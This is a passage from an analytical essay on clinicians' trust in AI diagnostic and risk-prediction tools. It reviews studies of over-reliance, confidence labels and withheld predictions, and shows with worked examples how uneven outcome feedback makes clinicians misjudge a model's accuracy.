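Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recorded both trust and behaviour for the same recommendations in their study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel and gave each of them 21 short invented cases, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it, before finding out whether it was correct.

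Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower, on average, than their trust in correct ones on a 7-point scale. Yet they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%). They rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16.5%), including 26 that they did not answer within a time limit. Excluding all unanswered cases, they accepted 51.7% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of the correct ones.

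Participants gained 10 points for each right decision and lost 10 for each wrong one, so the best policy was to accept a recommendation if it was more than 50% likely to be correct. Counting missing answers as rejections, they made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 52% for rejecting everything. Their ratings and choices therefore both showed some ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. But if a nurse accepts any recommendation that she rates above 4, a fall in trust from 5.5 to 4.7 won't change what she does.

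Choudhury and colleagues caution that they didn't test whether lower trust led individual participants to reject advice. The wrong recommendations were also tied to particular cases, so some of the difference in trust may come from the cases themselves. Participants never gave their own answer before seeing the advice, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated. This may also help explain why they accepted much more wrong advice than the dermatologists, who were specialists and had already committed to an answer.

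### Confidence labels

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites a 2020 experiment in which showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust, but didn't by itself improve the decisions they made with the model. This can happen if people recognise that the model is unsure but don't know the answer either.

Confidence displays can improve decisions under other conditions, if the confidence is informative. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 lay people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study solved about a quarter.

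On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the AI's correctness, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. The label was misleading on seven puzzles and showed medium confidence on the other five. Matching labels raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points, and misleading labels raised it by 2. A combined score for appropriate reliance was 0.47 with matching labels and 0.25 with misleading ones.

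Misleading labels made participants more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong suggestion, but they had a larger effect on whether participants accepted correct advice. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, participants accepted the correction more often than not if its label was high, but usually kept their own answer if the label was low.

These people responded sensibly to false information on the screen. A clinician who correctly believes that a model is right half the time can still follow the wrong predictions if the displayed probabilities are misleading. The size of the effect is less certain, because the matching and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, and some puzzles may have been harder.

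### Hiding unreliable predictions

Another approach is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, so that clinicians don't have to spot them. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. Each assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was contributing. A patient could have any combination of the three. The clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI and the other six with an AI's predictions.

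Across all the patients in the study, the AI was right 75% of the time. Jabbour and colleagues picked out 28 of its 135 predictions, of which only about 10% were right. Half of the clinicians could see these predictions. The others saw a message that the model deferred to them. The results for these 28 diagnoses were:

| Condition | Diagnostic accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
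|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 27% | 39% |
| Unreliable prediction visible | 56% | 43% | 44% |
| Unreliable prediction hidden | 64% | 21% | 46% |

Bad predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points, and hiding them restored most of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message overdiagnosed less and missed more diagnoses and treatments than those who worked without AI. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant, but a similar rise in missed treatments was.

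The threshold rule shows why the mix of errors matters even when accuracy hardly changes. Suppose 100 patients have a condition, 100 don't, and a missed diagnosis is four times as bad as an unnecessary one. Hiding the predictions adds 7 missed diagnoses, or 28 units of harm, and avoids 6 unnecessary ones, or 6 units. By this measure the clinicians did better without any AI, although the estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

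Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they tried to prevent this by making participants confirm that the message shown instead expressed no opinion. A hospital that withholds doubtful predictions would therefore need to find out how staff interpret missing predictions as well as the ones they see. It would also need a reliable way to identify doubtful predictions. Jabbour and colleagues chose them using the true diagnoses, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new patient.

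### What doctors do with live alerts

Few studies connect clinicians' trust in an AI to the quality of their decisions. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Only five measured attitudes, actions and performance together, and only two took place in real clinical settings. Clinicians who started with a better opinion of AI were usually more likely to accept its advice, but no study examined whether that opinion affected their performance.

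*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, is more encouraging. In 11 of its 57 studies, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and these studies reported benefits such as higher diagnostic accuracy. But three of the 11 also found over-reliance or related biases. Many of the systems also gave explanations or confidence signals, which could have improved decisions whether or not clinicians' trust was calibrated.

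The closest evidence on live risk prediction comes from *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026), a study of an American health system. A model there alerts hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating inpatients, to patients at high risk of dying within 30 days. The alert prompts a goals-of-care discussion about what treatment the patient would want. Hospitalists could record whether they agreed with the alert. They disagreed with 15.7% of the 1,830 alerts that received a response between December 2020 and December 2024, more often when the patient was younger or less severely ill.

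The model raised an alert when its score was 25% or more. Saleska and colleagues compared two ways of narrowing down these alerts, keeping only those the hospitalist agreed with and raising the threshold to 50%. Both were only slightly better than chance at separating patients who died from those who survived, with an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.57. For a yes-or-no judgement, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so hospitalists were only about 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to agree with an alert if the patient later died than if the patient survived. Keeping the alerts they agreed with found more of the patients who died than raising the threshold did, but it also produced more false alarms.

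The comparison was a hard test for the doctors because the model had already removed the patients who were obviously at low risk. Agreement also differs from stated confidence, since a hospitalist can agree that a patient is at high risk and still expect that patient to survive.

Agreement with the alert was a poor predictor of which patients would die, but it was associated with large differences in care. Hospitalists who agreed were much more likely to document a goals-of-care discussion, refer the patient to palliative care or change the resuscitation instructions. Saleska and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but a doctor who already planned such a discussion would probably also agree with the alert, so agreement may not have caused these actions.

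Other evidence suggests that alerts can prompt doctors to act. Some of the same researchers studied 537 patients in *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Documented discussions were about five times as likely among patients whose doctors received notifications as among matched controls. In a smaller pilot, *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, hospitalists agreed with the model about all 42 patients it identified as high-risk. When doctors agree with every alert, their agreement can't be used to distinguish correct alerts from false ones.

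A conversation about a patient's wishes does much less harm than an unnecessary operation, so the threshold for starting the conversation should be low. A hospitalist who thinks an alert is probably wrong might still be right to start it. Good use of these alerts may therefore depend less on how well doctors predict which patients will die than on whether they know how low the threshold is.

### Beyond accepting and rejecting

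Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that most evaluations of clinical AI assume that the clinician does the same task as the model and either accepts or rejects its output. The hospitalists' task is different from the mortality model's. The model predicts death, but the hospitalist has to decide what to discuss with the patient and when, and whether the hospitalist agrees with the prediction is only a small part of that decision.

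Sivaraman and colleagues point out that clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, or let it influence them without adopting it. Even a wrong diagnosis from an AI might lead a doctor to order a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient, yet most experiments would record only that the AI had misled the doctor. When a prediction arrives also matters. Clinicians in an experiment read the AI's output because it is in front of them, but on a ward it may arrive after they have placed the order. Clinicians may also use the AI in ways that no score for trust or reliance would capture, such as showing a colleague its explanation to justify a decision.

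These criticisms apply especially to risk flags, which rarely call for one specific action. They apply less to the dermatologists, whose job includes deciding whether a lesion looks malignant, although in a clinic they would also examine the patient and could take a biopsy.

Sivaraman and colleagues recommend keeping measures of trust and reliance where they suit the task, in experiments that place the AI within the clinician's wider work and measure the clinician's own goals. For a sepsis flag, researchers could record how soon clinicians examined the patient, which tests they ordered and when they gave antibiotics. If researchers recorded only antibiotics, a nurse who responded to a flag by checking the patient's blood pressure every half-hour would appear to have ignored it.

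## Which patient outcomes return to the clinician

Clinicians can check a model's flags against experience only if they learn what happened to the patients. This outcome feedback can be passive, arriving unprompted when a specialist writes back about a referral, or active, when the clinician seeks it out, for example by reopening the patient's record. Both kinds are scarce in much of hospital medicine. They are also uneven, because the chance that a clinician hears about a patient often depends on what the model predicted, what staff did or how the patient fared.

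Scarce feedback makes experience noisy, while uneven feedback makes it misleading. In the running example, 60 of the 150 flagged patients have the event. Let r₁ be the share of those 60 whose outcome the clinician learns, and r₀ the share of the other 90. The visible accuracy of the flags is then

60r₁ / (60r₁ + 90r₀)

If r₁ and r₀ are both 15%, the clinician learns the outcomes of 22 or 23 flagged patients, and the visible accuracy is 40%, give or take about 10 points. If r₁ is 30% and r₀ is 10%, the clinician learns of 18 correct flags and 9 false alarms, so the visible accuracy is two-thirds.

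### How often clinicians learn the outcome

In February 2006, 231 emergency physicians at hospitals within 100 kilometres of Ottawa estimated from memory how often they received outcome feedback. The medians were 10% of cases for passive feedback and 5% for active feedback. The 15% figure for Canadian emergency physicians is the sum of the two. The survey's abstract lists 7.5% for active feedback, so Wahba calculated a total of 17.5% in a letter to the journal. Neither total is quite sound, because medians can't simply be added and a doctor may look up a patient and also receive a letter about the same one. Individual estimates of passive feedback ranged from 0.5% to 90%.

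The usual American figure is less reliable. It says that 58% of internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) report learning the outcomes of patients they have handed over "sometimes" at most, and it probably comes from misreading a count as a percentage. *Closing the loop* (Shenvi, Feupe and colleagues, 2018) surveyed residents at a San Diego teaching hospital in May 2014, and 58 of the 78 who replied (74%) gave that answer. Only 18 of the 78 were emergency medicine residents, so at least 40 of the 60 internal medicine residents (67%) must have given it, and the 58% figure can't be right for this survey.

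Shenvi and colleagues also checked the hospital's computer logs from December 2012 to June 2013. Internal medicine residents reopened the patient's chart within 14 days after 53% of handoffs, compared with 3% for emergency medicine residents. Workflow probably explains the difference more than curiosity does, since ward residents may have to reopen a chart to finish discharge paperwork. On night admitting shifts, residents reopened only 3% of charts. The logs don't record conversations between colleagues or whether a resident who opened a chart learned the outcome.

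More recent surveys mostly concern ambulance staff. In *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback* (2025), a quarter of the more than 400 German ambulance workers surveyed never heard about patients' later treatment. In *Prevalence, predictors and outcomes of self-reported feedback for EMS professionals* (2024), about half of 299 ambulance staff had received some outcome feedback in the previous 30 days. All these figures describe patients in general, and clinicians may hear more, or less, about patients whom a model has flagged.

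### Handoff and discharge

An emergency doctor sees a sepsis flag at night, starts antibiotics and admits the patient. The ward team decides whether it was sepsis two days later, when the doctor is treating other people. Their conclusion may well differ from the doctor's. In one training programme, day teams changed the night team's diagnosis in 43.7% of 544 overnight admissions, and the change was major in 12.7% of all admissions.

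A doctor who takes over a patient could report back to the previous doctor but often doesn't. In 2018, hospitalists at two American teaching hospitals took over 618 patients from colleagues. About four days later, they had communicated with the previous doctor about 107 of them (17%). They had changed the previous doctor's decisions for 169 patients but had not communicated about 119 of these. One hospitalist said it would be uncomfortable to tell the boss he was wrong. A doctor who hears nothing may reasonably assume that the original plan worked.

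Handoffs often depend on how sick the patient is, so the outcomes a clinician sees can be a biased sample as well as a small one. Suppose 40 of the 60 correctly flagged patients move to intensive care before anyone confirms sepsis, while all 90 false alarms stay on the ward. The ward nurses then learn of 20 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so only 18% of the flags appear to be right. Intensive care staff see the other 40 correct flags and none of the false alarms, and could form a much better opinion of the same model.

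### Selective testing

Some outcomes stay unknown unless somebody orders a test. If the event in the running example is a blood clot in the lung and only the 150 flagged patients have a CT scan, the scans find 60 clots. The other 40 stay unknown because nobody scanned those patients.

The model's apparent accuracy depends on what the clinician assumes about those 850 unscanned patients. A clinician who considers only the scans would judge the model to be right 40% of the time. One who assumes that undiagnosed patients have no clot would count 60 correct flags and 850 correct non-flags, for an apparent accuracy of 91%, when the true figure is 87%. The second clinician would also think that the model had found every clot, when it had found 60% of them.

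The selective labels problem arises when human decisions determine which outcomes become known. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes how it affects models trained on past decisions. Let Y be the outcome, X the facts about a patient, and D a human decision that equals 1 if it allows the outcome to become known. The developer wants to estimate P(Y | X), the risk among all patients with those facts, but the data give P(Y | X, D = 1), the risk among those whom somebody chose to investigate. If doctors never investigate a certain kind of patient, the data contain no outcomes for such patients, and the model can only extrapolate.

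Testing a model only on cases with known outcomes may not reveal its errors on the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the outcome was available only if a call worker sent the case for investigation. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained on investigated cases did poorly on the rest, but the problem appeared only when the test included cases that call workers had confidently screened out. In the real data, including such cases made no difference to overall performance, perhaps because there were few of them.

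Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) point out in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that some health outcomes are available only for patients who receive treatment or remain in follow-up. They write the recorded outcome as ZY*, where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if somebody observed it and 0 if not. An unobserved clot and a confirmed absence of one are therefore both recorded as 0. A researcher who has also recorded Z can distinguish these cases, but a busy doctor who remembers only that no clot turned up probably can't tell whether the outcome was observed.

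Hospitals rarely scan only the flagged patients. Doctors also scan unflagged patients who worry them, and some missed clots cause symptoms that lead to a later scan. These scans reveal the misses that were easiest to notice.

### Delay

A junior doctor who spends three months in a clinic will leave long before anyone can fully check a model's one-year predictions. The outcomes the doctor sees in that time are unrepresentative, because a heart attack is known when it happens, but confirming that a patient did not have one takes the full year.

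If the 100 events in the running example are heart attacks spread evenly over the year, 25 happen in the first three months, 15 in flagged patients and 10 in unflagged ones. The model was right about the 15 and wrong about the 10, so the accuracy the doctor can see in these settled cases is 60%. This equals the model's sensitivity, because all the settled cases are patients who had a heart attack. If the doctor treats "no heart attack so far" as the final result, only 15 of the 150 flags, or 10%, appear correct.

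Clinicians can also miss outcomes that occur within weeks. The mortality model that Saleska and colleagues studied predicts death within 30 days, but a hospitalist may work in blocks of one or two weeks. The hospitalist could finish a block with the patient still alive and never learn whether the model's alert was right.

Feedback on slow outcomes also arrives when clinicians are attending to newer cases. Ambulance staff who kept diaries of all the feedback they received, including comments on their performance, got 68.8% of it within a day and 10.8% after more than two weeks. *Feedback for Emergency Ambulance Staff* (2023) describes a scheme that took one to six months to report outcomes. The person who ran it worried that feedback so long after the event might be "a waste of time".

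### Selective return

Emergency doctors often learn what happened to a discharged patient because the patient comes back. One clinician in *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* (2024) said that feedback often doesn't come unless the patient is a "bounce back", someone whose treatment has failed and who now needs admission. Strauss, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 11 emergency clinicians in *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* (2022) and found that news of outcomes was mostly unavailable and "predominantly negative" when it came. Some doctors kept lists of patients to look up, but one could follow only a couple from each shift. These searches are selective too, because doctors tend to look up the patients they are worried or curious about.

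Formal feedback can be skewed in the same way. *The use of outcome feedback by emergency medicine physicians* (2019) describes a "return visit report", which 83% of the 40 physicians who answered a survey said they frequently reviewed. Even a doctor who read every report would learn little about patients who recovered at home.

Selective return makes flags look more accurate than they are and non-flags look less accurate. Suppose the hospital sends home all 1,000 patients in the running example, and half of those who have the event return, along with 2% of the others. Staff then see about 30 correct flags and 2 false alarms, so 94% of the flags they see are correct, compared with 40% of all flags. They also see 20 missed events and about 16 correct non-flags, so 44% of the non-flags they see are correct, compared with 95.3% of all non-flags. The model's overall accuracy among the patients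 who return is 68%.

Patients who do badly may also go to another hospital. *Influence of Previous Emergency Department Visit Information on Care of Current Patients* reports that 8.2% of American emergency patients revisit within three days, and that 32% of these revisits are to a different institution. About 26 of every 1,000 patients therefore go to a different hospital within three days, and the first hospital may never learn of these visits unless the two share records.

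A patient's choice of hospital can depend on what went wrong. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (2023) gives the example of a patient avoiding a physician after being harmed by an error. If a model failed to flag that patient and the physician sent them home, the physician will probably keep overrating the model. Some patients die at home, and because autopsies are now rare, what the model missed may go undiscovered.

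### Correct warnings that look false

In all these cases, better follow-up could in principle supply the missing outcome. The second hospital has a record of the visit, and a scan would have found the clot. Treatment creates a harder problem because it can change the outcome. Even a complete record of a treated patient doesn't show what would have happened without the treatment.

Suppose the model warns of sepsis eight hours ahead, staff give antibiotics early, and this prevents half of the 60 events among flagged patients. The hospital now records 30 events and 120 apparent false alarms among the 150 flags. The PPV has fallen from 40% to 20%, although the model has flagged exactly the same patients. More generally, if treatment averts a share e of the events among flagged patients,

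apparent PPV = PPV × (1 − e)

A treatment that always worked would reduce the apparent PPV to zero. If treatment averts half of the flagged events, accuracy also falls from 87% to 84%, and sensitivity falls from 60% to 43% because the 40 missed events still happen.

One in four of the 120 apparent false alarms was a success, but clinicians can't tell which ones. A patient who received antibiotics and stayed well might have been about to develop sepsis, or might never have been at risk. The 40% sepsis rate among flagged held-out cases is limited in a similar way, because those patients also received the usual care of the time. It estimates how often flagged patients develop sepsis when staff don't act on the flag, but staff on the ward now do act on it.

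Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, describe how the distribution of outcomes may change as clinicians respond to a model's predictions. The better the model and the treatment work, the faster the model appears to deteriorate. They warn that refitting the model to the new data may not be the best response. If patients with these blood results rarely develop sepsis because staff have been treating them, a refitted model could learn that they are at low risk and stop flagging the patients who benefit most.

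A supplier could attribute any number of false alarms to successful prevention, and no one could refute this from the PPV alone. The total number of events gives some check. If flags prevent 30 of 100 events, the total among similar patients should fall to 70, but it would stay near 100 if the extra false alarms came from a faulty update that flagged the wrong people. Even a real fall is only suggestive evidence of prevention, because patients and recording habits also change.

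### Predictions that come true because staff act on them

Acting on a prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention doctors who predict whether comatose patients will recover when deciding whether to extend life support. If a model predicts that a patient won't recover and doctors withdraw life support because of it, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. No one can then find out whether the patient would have recovered with more time.

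In the running example, suppose staff withhold care from flagged patients because they expect them to do badly, and this causes the event in 30 of the 90 flagged patients who would otherwise not have had it. The hospital then records 90 events among the 150 flagged patients. The 30 additional events improve the model's measured performance, raising PPV from 40% to 60%, accuracy from 87% to 90% and sensitivity from 60% to 69%.

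van Amsterdam and colleagues call models like this harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. A hospital that judged its models by apparent PPV could therefore retire the sepsis model that prevented 30 events and keep the one that led to 30 more.

A prediction can fulfil itself without causing harm. Some of the hospitalists who agreed with a mortality alert changed the patient's resuscitation instructions. If that patient's heart later stops and staff don't attempt resuscitation, the alert has contributed to the death it predicted. But if the patient didn't want to be resuscitated, the alert helped staff respect that choice.

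A flag can also change the recorded outcome without changing whether the patient had the condition. If a hospital's definition of sepsis counts antibiotic orders, a flag that prompts antibiotics can cause a patient who never had sepsis to be recorded as a case. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. If acting on flags averted 30 events and caused 30 others, the PPV would still be 40%, even though the flags had changed the outcomes of 60 people.

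### Effects on the four cells

The table treats each mechanism separately, although several can affect the same patient. The four cells are correct flags, false alarms, missed events and correct non-flags.

| Mechanism | Cells it hides or changes | How the model then looks |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff or discharge, whatever the outcome | Hides all four in equal proportion | The same on average, but from fewer cases |
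| Transfer of the sickest patients to another unit | Hides correct flags and missed events | Flags look worse and non-flags better |
| Testing only flagged patients | Hides missed events and correct non-flags | Better if the clinician assumes untested patients are healthy; worse if only tested patients count |
| Delay | Hides false alarms and correct non-flags until the period ends, and any event still to come | Flags look better and non-flags worse if only settled cases count; the reverse if "not yet" counts as "no" |
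| Return to the same hospital after doing badly | Hides most false alarms and correct non-flags | Flags look better and non-flags worse |
| Going to another hospital after doing badly | Hides correct flags and missed events | Flags look worse and non-flags better |
| Treatment that averts the event | Turns correct flags into apparent false alarms | Worse |
| Withheld care that causes the event | Turns false alarms into apparently correct flags | Better |

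## How uneven feedback shifts a clinician's estimate

In the running example, the flags' visible accuracy depended on how often the clinician heard about correct flags and how often about false alarms. The same calculation applies to any group of predictions.

Let p be the model's true accuracy for a group of patients, s₁ the chance that the clinician learns the outcome when the model was right, and s₀ the chance when it was wrong. Out of N predictions, the clinician sees N × p × s₁ successes and N × (1 − p) × s₀ errors. Visible accuracy is the successes as a share of both:

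v = p·s₁ / (p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀)

Dividing the successes by the errors gives a simpler version in terms of odds:

v / (1 − v) = p / (1 − p) × s₁ / s₀

Uneven feedback multiplies a clinician's estimate of the odds that the model is right by s₁/s₀, where s₁ is the share of the model's successes the clinician hears about and s₀ is the share of its errors. The size of the distortion depends only on this ratio. A clinician who hears about 10% of successes and 2% of errors will overestimate the odds fivefold, as will one who hears about 50% and 10%, but the first will take longer to reach that estimate.

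### One model in two departments

In the running example, the model is right about 810 of the 850 unflagged patients (95.3%) and misses 40 events. Suppose an emergency department sends all 850 home. Everyone with a missed event comes back, and staff happen to learn the outcomes of 5% of the others.

A day-surgery clinic uses the same model on similar patients. All the patients who stay well attend a check-up, but most of those who fall ill go to another hospital, and the clinic hears about only 10% of them.

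| | Correct non-flags seen | Missed events seen | Visible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 40.5 of 810 | 40 of 40 | 50.3% |
| Day-surgery clinic | 810 of 810 | 4 of 40 | 99.5% |

Visible accuracy is 45 points too low in the emergency department and 4 points too high in the clinic. With a tolerance of 5 points, the clinic's staff would count as calibrated. But an unflagged patient's true risk is 4.7%, and the clinic's figures imply 0.5%, which is too low by a factor of about ten. The emergency department's figures imply 49.7%, which is too high by about the same factor.

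The emergency department's flags look much more reliable than they are because staff see all 60 correct ones but only 4.5 of the 90 false alarms. Staff would conclude that flags are more reliable than non-flags, although non-flags are more reliable.

More experience doesn't correct any of this, and would make the doctor more certain of a wrong number. An emergency doctor's estimate for non-flags would be 50%, give or take 6 points, after about 80 outcomes, and still 50%, give or take 2 points, after 800.

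Predictions of middling accuracy are the most vulnerable, at least in percentage points. If k is the ratio s₁/s₀ and is greater than 1, the largest possible overestimate is

(√k − 1) / (√k + 1)

which occurs when p = 1 / (1 + √k). For a clinician who is three times as likely to hear about a success as about an error, this is 27 points, at a true accuracy of 37%. The flags in the running example are close to that worst case, which is why this ratio made two-thirds of them appear right. It would raise the non-flags only from 95.3% to 98.4%.

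### How fast belief could move

These are the figures a clinician would reach after a great deal of experience. To illustrate the path there, suppose the clinician starts with the belief b and adjusts it after each outcome she sees:

new b = b + λ(c − b)

Here c is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong, and λ is the share of the surprise that she absorbs. With λ = 0.05, a clinician who starts at 95.3% rises by 0.2 points after a correct non-flag and falls by 4.8 points after a miss. After n outcomes, her expected belief is

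v + (b₀ − v)(1 − λ)ⁿ

where b₀ is the starting belief.

| Outcomes seen | Emergency department | Day-surgery clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 77% | 97.0% |
| 20 | 66% | 98.0% |
| 40 | 56% | 99.0% |
| 80 | 51% | 99.4% |

In the emergency department, 40 outcomes correspond to about 420 unflagged patients. Individual doctors' estimates would typically differ from the 56% by about 8 points, because some would happen to see more misses than others.

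The rule is an illustration, and the value of λ is an assumption. It also makes old evidence fade, so the published accuracy soon counts for almost nothing. A clinician could instead treat the published figure as if it were experience with S earlier patients. If she then sees n outcomes, of which m are successes, her belief becomes

(S × b₀ + m) / (S + n)

After she sees 40 outcomes in the emergency department, her estimate is 59% if S is 10, 82% if S is 100, and 93% if S is 850, the number of unflagged patients behind the published figure. Even with S at 850, her estimate approaches 50.3% as she sees more outcomes, because the rule treats those outcomes as a fair sample.

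Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, provide some evidence on how much people change their estimates after feedback. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 participants used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been correct and reported how likely it was to be correct in future, from 0 to 100. The report didn't change in 67.3% of trials. When it did, it moved by roughly a fifth of the difference between the outcome and the previous report. Counting unchanged reports as zero, the average movement was about 6% of that difference, close to the assumed λ of 0.05. The comparison is rough because the tasks didn't involve patients.

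A clinician's belief about the AI can change without changing the number they report. On a slider from 0 to 100, the 0.2 points that a correct non-flag adds are too small to record, while the 4.8 points that a miss takes away would be visible. Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their report after a larger surprise. They estimate that, for someone who believes the AI is 95% accurate, the odds of a change are about three times as high after an error as after a success. A clinician's stated confidence might therefore stay at 95% for weeks and then drop after one missed case.

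Participants who never changed their reported estimate of the AI's accuracy were off by 29.5 points at both the start and the end. The others improved from 30.5 points off to 21.1. Changing their estimates helped them because they saw the result of every trial. In the emergency department, where feedback is uneven, it would make estimates less accurate. A doctor who memorised the AI's published accuracy and ignored her own cases would have the most accurate estimate there, at least until the model changed.

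### The gap after launch

Suppose the hospital tells all staff before launch that the correct figure for non-flags is 95.3%, and everyone gives that figure in a survey on the first day. The trust gap for non-flags is then zero. Under the learning rule with λ = 0.05, the gap after 40 outcomes is −39 points in the emergency department and +4 in the clinic, although both have the same model and the same training. A gap of zero at launch is evidence that staff remembered the briefing, but little evidence of what they will believe six months later.

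A gap can also change because follow-up has changed. If the clinic gains access to the neighbouring hospital's records and learns of half the missed events instead of 10%, visible accuracy falls from 99.5% to 97.6%. The model has stayed the same and the staff's estimate of it is improving, though they may complain that the model has got worse.

A more serious problem arises if the hospital updates its accuracy figure from the outcomes that staff see. The survey then compares belief with visible accuracy, v, instead of true accuracy, a:

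b − v = (b − a) − (v − a)

If experience has brought the clinician's belief to v, the measured gap is zero and the real gap is v − a.

| Department | Clinician's belief | Gap from visible accuracy | Gap from true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 50.3% | 0 | −45 points |
| Emergency department | 95.3% | +45 points | 0 |
| Day-surgery clinic | 99.5% | 0 | +4 points |
| Day-surgery clinic | 95.3% | −4 points | 0 |

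The hospital would praise the clinicians whose beliefs had drifted and offer retraining to those who were right. Neither a larger survey nor more months of data would reveal the mistake, because the same missing outcomes affect both quantities in the subtraction.

The hospital might try to avoid this by assuming that every patient with no recorded event stayed well. This gives the right figure in the emergency department, 810 correct non-flags out of 850, because every missed event there is on record. In the clinic, it counts the 36 patients with unrecorded events as correct non-flags, along with the 810 who stayed well, so the figure is still wrong at 99.5%. Clinicians may make the same assumption in their own estimates.

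### What people assume about outcomes they don't see

The visible-accuracy formula assumes that clinicians ignore the missing outcomes. In the emergency department, this gives an estimate of 50%, which contradicts what a doctor knows about her patients. If she knows that 10% of all patients have the event, she can work out that even if the model missed every one of them, 750 of the 850 non-flags (88.2%) would still be right. She may not do this calculation, but she probably has some sense that most of the people she sends home are fine.

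Older research on selective feedback still gives reasons to expect trouble. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarise a model they published in 1978 to explain why people stay confident in poor judgement. An employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. The success of those she hired depends partly on how many applicants were suitable, how few she took, and whether the job made them better. Suppose 60% of applicants would do well, and an employer with no ability to judge them picks 20 at random. She can expect 12 successes, and if good training helps half of the other eight succeed, she will see 16, an 80% success rate.

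Einhorn and Hogarth found that, in their model, people could learn and keep this sort of overconfidence under a wide range of conditions. They also cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which people remembered outcomes as counts rather than proportions. A count leaves out the cases in which nothing happened. An emergency doctor may be able to name three patients the model missed last winter but have no idea how many unflagged patients she saw.

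Later experiments complicate this account. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, gave people selective and biased feedback in a simple decision task and found that it didn't impair their performance. People partly reconstructed their experience from what they knew about the task in general. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) tested this idea in three more experiments, in which feedback depended either on people's decisions or on the outcomes themselves. The results supported the hypothesis that when people don't see a case's outcome, they store the case in memory with the outcome they think most likely.

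This habit would correct the emergency doctor's estimate for non-flags. She sees 40 misses and 40.5 patients who stayed well, assumes the other 769.5 also stayed well, and arrives at 95.3%. It would not help in the clinic, where the unseen cases are the misses.

For flags, the result depends on what the clinician believed beforehand. Suppose two doctors each learn the outcomes of 15% of the 150 flagged patients, with the same share of correct flags and false alarms revealed, so each sees 9 correct flags and 13.5 false alarms. One starts out believing that 40% of flags are right. She therefore thinks any unseen flag is more likely to be a false alarm, counts all 127.5 of them that way, and estimates that 9 of the 150 flags were correct, or 6%. The other starts out believing that 80% are right, counts the unseen flags as correct, and estimates 91%. The feedback was even, and the visible-accuracy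 formula would predict no drift for either doctor.

The example is exaggerated, because a clinician knows more about a patient than whether the model raised a flag, and could expect the event in some unseen cases but not in others. Still, it shows that two doctors with identical experience can reach different estimates. *Living and Learning* (2012) reported something similar in two experiments in which people played a recruitment officer. When participants received no feedback on rejected applicants, they treated their own expectation that those applicants were unsuitable as if it were feedback. The fewer people they hired, the lower they believed the share of suitable applicants to be.

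In *Living and Learning*, participants kept wrong beliefs when the sample they had chosen seemed to confirm them. Those whose task was to perform well hired few applicants and kept their mistaken beliefs, while those whose task was to learn hired more, saw a more representative sample and corrected themselves. The paper concludes that people respond to what is in the sample they see but can't adjust for how it came about, even when their own decisions produced it.

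These findings are more compatible with the result of Elwin and colleagues than they seem. Filling in missing outcomes with expected ones tends to preserve the starting estimate, so a clinician who begins with a good estimate may drift less than the formula predicts, while one who begins with a bad estimate may never discover the error. In the learning rule, the influence of the starting belief fades after a few dozen outcomes, but I expect it to matter more than the rule implies.

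### Agreement in place of outcomes

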